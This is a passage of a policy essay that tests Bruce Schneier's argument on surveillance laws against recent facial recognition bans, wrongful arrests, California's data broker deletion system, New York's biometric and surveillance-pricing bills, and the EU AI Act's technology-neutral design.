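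This is the best evidence for Schneier's remark about small wins, because the first campaign left an organization ready for the next one. But both campaigns were about streetlight cameras, so they are weak evidence on whether a facial recognition ban in particular leads to further wins. The council members who changed sides also had more immediate reasons. One cited fears that immigration authorities were using the cameras. Two others withdrew support after learning that police had used the readers to track an officer and a domestic violence victim during an internal investigation. The department said its policy allowed this.

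The San Diego council acted through a yearly review of all the police department's surveillance tools. In the December 2025 review, members had let the license plate readers continue. They approved 52 of 54 policies unanimously and argued over the readers and the streetlights. San Diego thus used a general review to decide on two specific technologies, a combination that Schneier doesn't consider in his essay or its postscript.

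### Arrests of the wrong person

Schneier's three steps describe surveillance that works and leave out the harm done when the first step identifies the wrong person. His proposed rule for identification concerned people's knowledge and consent, and would not by itself have required accuracy.

Robert Dillon, a commercial crabber in Florida, spent a night in jail after police in Jacksonville Beach used a false facial recognition match to get a warrant. Dillon lived five hours away and told them he had never been to the city. According to the ACLU of Florida, which is helping to represent him, the police's warrant application omitted that the suspect was a regular at the restaurant involved and that a plate reader search had not found Dillon's car nearby. The ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) lists him among 15 people in the United States known to have been wrongly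 arrested in this way. The Post had counted seven in 2024. The rise could reflect better detection as well as more arrests, and the true number may be much higher because police often conceal the technology's role.

When the culprit isn't in the database, a face search can still return an innocent lookalike. Police may then put that person's photo in a lineup beside people who look less like the suspect, and the witness picks the lookalike. ACLU of Georgia attributes at least seven wrongful arrests to such lineups. Most of the people wrongly arrested have been Black, though Dillon is white. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* notes that the best algorithms now show very small differences between groups. But a more accurate search can still lead to a bad arrest if officers treat its result as proof.

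An alternative to a ban is to allow the searches but require independent evidence before an arrest, and many departments already have such a rule. Yet a Post investigation that Lazzaro summarizes found that 15 departments in 12 states had arrested people on a face match alone. In six of the eight wrongful arrests it examined, police had not checked the person's alibi. A ban protects people earlier by keeping a false match from reaching the detective, unless a neighboring department provides it.

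## Laws on data trading and unequal treatment, and the lesson for AI regulation

Bans on facial recognition deal only with identification. Schneier also wanted rules on correlation and discrimination, and some American governments have since written such rules. California lets residents order data brokers to delete their personal data, and New York City's council has voted to stop businesses from using personal data to set prices. Neither measure depends on how a company identified someone.

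### California's data broker laws

Schneier wrote in his essay that only one American law dealt with data brokers, a 2018 Vermont law that made them register and explain in broad terms what they collect. He overlooked California's registration law, AB 1202, which the state passed in October 2019 and which took effect on January 1, 2020, 19 days before the essay appeared. The error does little to weaken his argument, because brokers that registered in California could go on trading as before.

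The California Consumer Privacy Act, which took effect the same day, went further by letting people tell a business to stop selling their data and to delete whatever it had collected from them. But brokers mostly collect data from other companies, so the right to deletion rarely applied to them, and anyone who wanted to opt out had to contact each broker separately. Reporters found 35 brokers that made this harder by adding code to their deletion pages to keep the pages out of Google's search results, according to *California's Privacy Delete Button* (Jackson, 2026).

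The Delete Act of 2023 replaced the separate requests with a single one. State Senator Josh Becker wrote the law, as ABC7 Los Angeles' *California's Delete Act forces brokers to erase personal data starting Aug. 1* (2026) notes. Residents use a state website, the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP), which opened in January 2026. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *DROP FAQ* (2026) explains most of the process:

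1. A resident proves that she lives in California. A separate state system checks this, and DROP stores only the result.
2. She enters her name, phone number and email address. She can add her car's identification number and her phone's advertising ID, a number that apps use to recognize the phone.
3. DROP turns each entry into a scrambled code, a method known as hashing. The same entry always produces the same code, but the code is hard to turn back into the entry.
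4. Every registered broker scrambles its own records in the same way and looks for matching codes. When it finds one, it has to delete that record unless an exemption applies.
5. The broker reports the outcome, which can take up to 90 days. Jackson adds that the process repeats every 45 days, so a broker that gets hold of her data again has to delete it again.

The advertising ID is relevant to Schneier's point about names because a broker may know where a phone has been without knowing whose it is. DROP can use the ID to find that record too, but it will miss a record filed only under an email address the resident gave up years ago.

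Data brokers had to start processing deletion requests from California's DROP system on August 1, 2026. By early October, more than 550,000 people had signed up, or about 1.4 percent of Californians. Of those people, 99 percent had data deleted by at least one broker, and 70 percent by at least 100 of the more than 650 brokers that receive requests. Many of the other brokers may have had no record to delete. The figures come from the brokers' own reports and don't show how much data about each person remains.

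The law also leaves out much of what Schneier meant by correlation. Brokers may keep information that comes from public records or that people gave them directly. Google and Facebook, his main examples, collect most of their data from their own users, so a law about brokers largely doesn't apply to them. A department store like the one he describes could keep its record of a customer's visits, though it might no longer be able to buy data on her income from a broker. Brokers can also keep selling the data of anyone who doesn't sign up, whereas Schneier objected to any sale of data without people's knowledge or consent.

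### Barred lawyers and personal prices in New York

Madison Square Garden has used facial recognition to keep out lawyers who are suing it. The company also turned away a mother chaperoning a Girl Scout troop at Radio City Music Hall because she worked at a law firm that was suing it. *Momentum builds to ban Madison Square Garden's 'surveillance empire'* (Lane, 2026) describes these exclusions and the campaign against them.

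This case includes all of Schneier's steps, but the choice of identifier matters more than he allowed. Law firms usually publish their lawyers' photographs next to their names, so a venue can easily assemble a file of faces to look for. It has no similar file of gaits or phone numbers. It could check the names on tickets, but would miss anyone who came on somebody else's booking. A ban on face scans would therefore make it much harder to keep these lawyers out.

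A New York City Council bill would forbid stores, arenas and other businesses open to the public from identifying customers by face, iris, voice, fingerprint or gait. Businesses could not sell or share such data, and customers could sue for up to $5,000 for each intentional or reckless violation. By August 2026, 28 of the council's 51 members had sponsored the bill and Mayor Zohran Mamdani's administration supported it, but Speaker Julie Menin had not endorsed it. Madison Square Garden replied in an unsigned statement that people have always recognized each other's faces and now do it electronically.

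Menin's own bill dealt with surveillance pricing, the practice of setting a person's price using data collected about them. The council passed it on November 12, 2026. The ban applies online and in stores, with fines of up to $1,000 per transaction (Kim, 2026, *NYC Council passes ban on 'surveillance pricing' that relies on personal data*). The vote was 44–5, and New York became the second city to pass such a ban, after Seattle (Smalley, 2026, *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*). The state legislature had approved a similar measure in June. Uber was among the companies that opposed the city's ban (Tissera, 2026, *Julie Menin’s surveillance pricing ban passes the council*).

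The council cited an investigation of Target's app, which offered a television for $499 inside a store and $599 in the parking lot. The price depended on the phone's location, so a ban on facial recognition, or on all biometric scanning, would not have affected it. Target would not have needed to recognize the same shopper twice. A rule on discrimination can therefore cover conduct that rules on identification would not.

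The bill applies to any technology but covers only pricing. It would not help the lawyers, because Madison Square Garden refused them entry rather than charging them more. A store could also still show expensive coats to one customer and cheap ones to another. The exceptions may also cause trouble. Smalley reports that the bill allows "bona fide" discounts, such as loyalty programs and reductions for students and veterans. A store could raise the price of a coat to $300 for everyone and then send most customers a personal code for $60 off. Customers without a code would pay more because of what the store knows about them, and the city would have to decide whether the codes were bona fide discounts.

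Violations will often be hard to prove because a shopper sees only one price and many companies deny the practice. Two people with phones could show that a price differs between a store and its parking lot. Detecting a price that depends on someone's purchase history would take many test accounts or access to the company's software.

Campaigners support both kinds of rule. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a New York privacy group, praised the pricing ban the day after it passed and in the same statement repeated its demand for a ban on biometric surveillance by businesses. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) testified for the pricing bill and urged the mayor to sign it, according to EPIC's *New York City Becomes the Latest City to Ban Surveillance Pricing*. EPIC also supports a federal moratorium on biometric surveillance.

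### How much four different rules would cover

Democrats in both houses of Congress reintroduced that moratorium bill in September 2026. It would bar federal agencies from identifying people by "faces, voices, gait or other permanent physical characteristics" (IANS, *US Congresswoman reintroduces bill to curb federal use of facial recognition*, 2026). States and cities would have to adopt similar moratoriums to receive certain federal grants. Courts could not admit evidence from unlawful searches, and people could sue if an agency misused their data. Only a later act of Congress could lift the ban.

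Since February 2, 2025, the European Union's AI Act has barred police from using biometrics to identify people remotely and in real time in public places. The ban has narrow exceptions, such as preventing a specific and imminent terrorist threat or finding a missing child (Mills, 2026, *Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced*). The Act also bans indiscriminately collecting face images from the internet or security cameras to build recognition databases, which is how Clearview AI got its pictures.

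The table compares these two with a ban that names only facial recognition, like Somerville's, and with a hypothetical rule that bars everyone from singling out the same person over time without consent. Schneier did not propose a rule this absolute, but it shows what the broadest wording would involve.

| Identifier | Facial recognition ban | Federal moratorium bill | EU ban on live identification | Rule on any identification without consent |
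|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | Yes | Yes | Yes, for police in public places | Yes |
| Gait | No | Yes | Yes, on the same terms | Yes |
| Clothing | No | Probably not | Probably not | Only if it singles out the same person over time |
| License plate | No | No | No | Unclear, because it identifies a car |
| Phone signal | No | No | No | Yes, if the number stays the same |

The measures also differ in whom they bind. The moratorium bill applies to federal agencies and the EU ban on live identification applies to police, so neither would stop Madison Square Garden from using facial recognition. Europe's data protection law does restrict what a business there may do with faces. In 2020, San Francisco police got a name by having another agency search a photograph. The EU ban would not cover that search because the image was not live, though the Act has weaker rules for searches of recorded images.

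Gait falls under the EU ban because the Act's definition of biometric identification includes behavior, and its preamble lists gait as an example. American drafters have used a less certain test. Reason (2021) reported that an earlier version of the moratorium bill covered gait, voice and other "immutable" characteristics but left out fingerprints. Someone's gait changes with age or a bad knee, so it qualifies mainly because the bill names it. For an unnamed trait, such as body size, a court would have to decide whether it is permanent enough to count as immutable. Writing style isn't a physical characteristic, so neither version of the bill would cover language models that identify anonymous authors.

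A carefully worded definition can make a rule cover more than its title suggests. A bill in the Massachusetts Legislature defines face recognition to include software that logs features of someone's face, head or body to infer where they are. That might cover Track, the video search tool, when an investigator searches by body size, though a search for a red coat would probably remain legal.

The rule on any identification has the opposite problem. It would cover even a guard at Madison Square Garden with a folder of photographs, so the company's comparison with ordinary human recognition has some merit. A phone network has to recognize phones to connect calls, and a parking garage has to recognize cars to charge their owners. Lawmakers would need exceptions for these, and the more exceptions they wrote, the more the rule would resemble a list of particular technologies and uses. They would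 also have to define consent. If a sign at the door were enough, the department store could put one up and continue as before.

Inspectors would also have a harder job. They can look for face-matching software on a company's computers, but a ceiling receiver that counts visitors may look exactly like one that recognizes them. The difference is how long the store keeps the numbers and what it links them to.

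Some lawmakers prefer to restrict technologies one at a time. In October 2026, Representative Rashida Tlaib, a sponsor of the moratorium, introduced a separate bill against automated mass surveillance systems such as license plate readers (CBS News, *Rep. Rashida Tlaib introduces bill to prohibit federal funding for Flock technology*).

### Applying the argument to AI law

Schneier's essay mentions machine learning only as a part of facial recognition, so any lesson for AI law is an inference. By analogy, a law against one kind of AI system would have the same weakness as a law against one identifier, because a company could get the same result by other means. In surveillance pricing, for example, a store could use an AI model to estimate the most that each customer would pay, or a spreadsheet that adds $20 for anyone from a rich neighborhood. A law that covered only AI pricing would not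 apply to the spreadsheet, but New York's ban would apply to both because both rely on personal data.

Brian Williamson, a technology policy consultant, makes a similar point in an essay for the Center for European Policy Analysis. If AI makes mass surveillance cheap, he writes, "we do not need an AI law," though a surveillance law may be necessary. He notes that rail safety rules from the steam era still apply to diesel and electric trains. He also argues that a rule for AI alone can make people less safe. If only AI systems have to meet costly requirements, organizations may keep relying on people even where an AI system would make fewer mistakes.

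Williamson, however, uses neutrality to argue for less regulation, while Schneier used it to argue for more. AEI's *As Congress Releases the AI Regulatory Hounds, A Reminder* (2025) goes further than Williamson and concludes that there should be no AI regulation at all, arguing that killing is already illegal whether the killer uses a hammer or a machine that runs AI. The article also mocks Colorado's definition of an AI system as so broad that it would be hard to exclude a light switch. This is a little unfair, because the definition requires a system to infer how to produce its output, which a light switch doesn't do. But drafters of AI laws do face the same problem as anyone writing a rule on all identification, because a definition broad enough to cover everything important will also cover much that is harmless.

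Dickinson argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that the general law of contracts, injuries and crimes is ready for new technology, and that new statutes tend to protect established companies and go out of date. Schneier had less confidence in existing law, writing that rules against discrimination by race or gender were already "ineffectual" against modern surveillance. New York's experience supports him, because those rules don't help lawyers who were barred for working at a particular firm. A store that openly displays a higher price to one customer hasn't obviously committed fraud, either. People who think these practices are wrong need a new rule, even if it doesn't mention AI.

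The law professor Paul Ohm gave a reason to prefer specific wording in *The Argument Against Technology-Neutral Surveillance Laws* (2010). A neutral law applies even to technologies that nobody had in mind when it passed, so legislators may never debate whether it still strikes the right balance. A specific law goes out of date, and legislators then have to look at the new technology and decide again.

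That works best for laws that permit surveillance. Suppose a law lets police, without much oversight, record the phone numbers someone dials. If its wording is neutral enough to include internet traffic, police gain a far more revealing power without a new vote. Specific wording in a ban has the opposite effect, because police can use a new technology that the ban doesn't cover until legislators act. The federal moratorium bill avoids this for biometrics, since an agency that wanted the technology would first have to persuade Congress. Legislators who reconsider a law can also leave people with less protection, as when California let its law on officers' cameras expire.

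The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the EU's AI Act was meant to be technology-neutral. It defined AI broadly and sorted systems by the risk of their intended use, so software for hiring or policing would face stricter rules than a spam filter. But the model behind a system like ChatGPT, which appeared in late 2022, can write essays, screen job applicants and produce code, so it has no single intended use by which to classify it.

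EU lawmakers responded with rules for general-purpose models themselves. All providers must document their models, summarize the training data and follow copyright law. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, roughly what 10,000 of the leading AI chips of 2023 could do in a month. Providers of those models must also test them for dangerous behavior, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. France, Germany and Italy had objected during the negotiations that the Act was supposed to regulate applications rather than the technology.

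A 2025 article examined nine policy documents, including the final Act, to see how EU institutions, companies and campaigners used the concepts of technology neutrality and future-proofing. It concluded that the specific rules for general-purpose models had widened the Act's reach, and that the Act would have been badly out of date without them. The article is good evidence of what the Act covers, since the earlier categories plainly didn't fit such models. But a close reading of nine documents, all chosen because they mention one or both concepts, can't show whether the rules have prevented any harm.

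The threshold of 10²⁵ calculations also has the weakness that Schneier saw in facial recognition bans. A developer who finds a way to train an equally capable model with fewer calculations can stay below it, unless the Commission classifies that model as a systemic risk anyway. The Commission can also change the threshold without a new law. That helps the rule keep up with the technology, but it bypasses much of the legislative debate that Ohm wanted specific laws to provoke.
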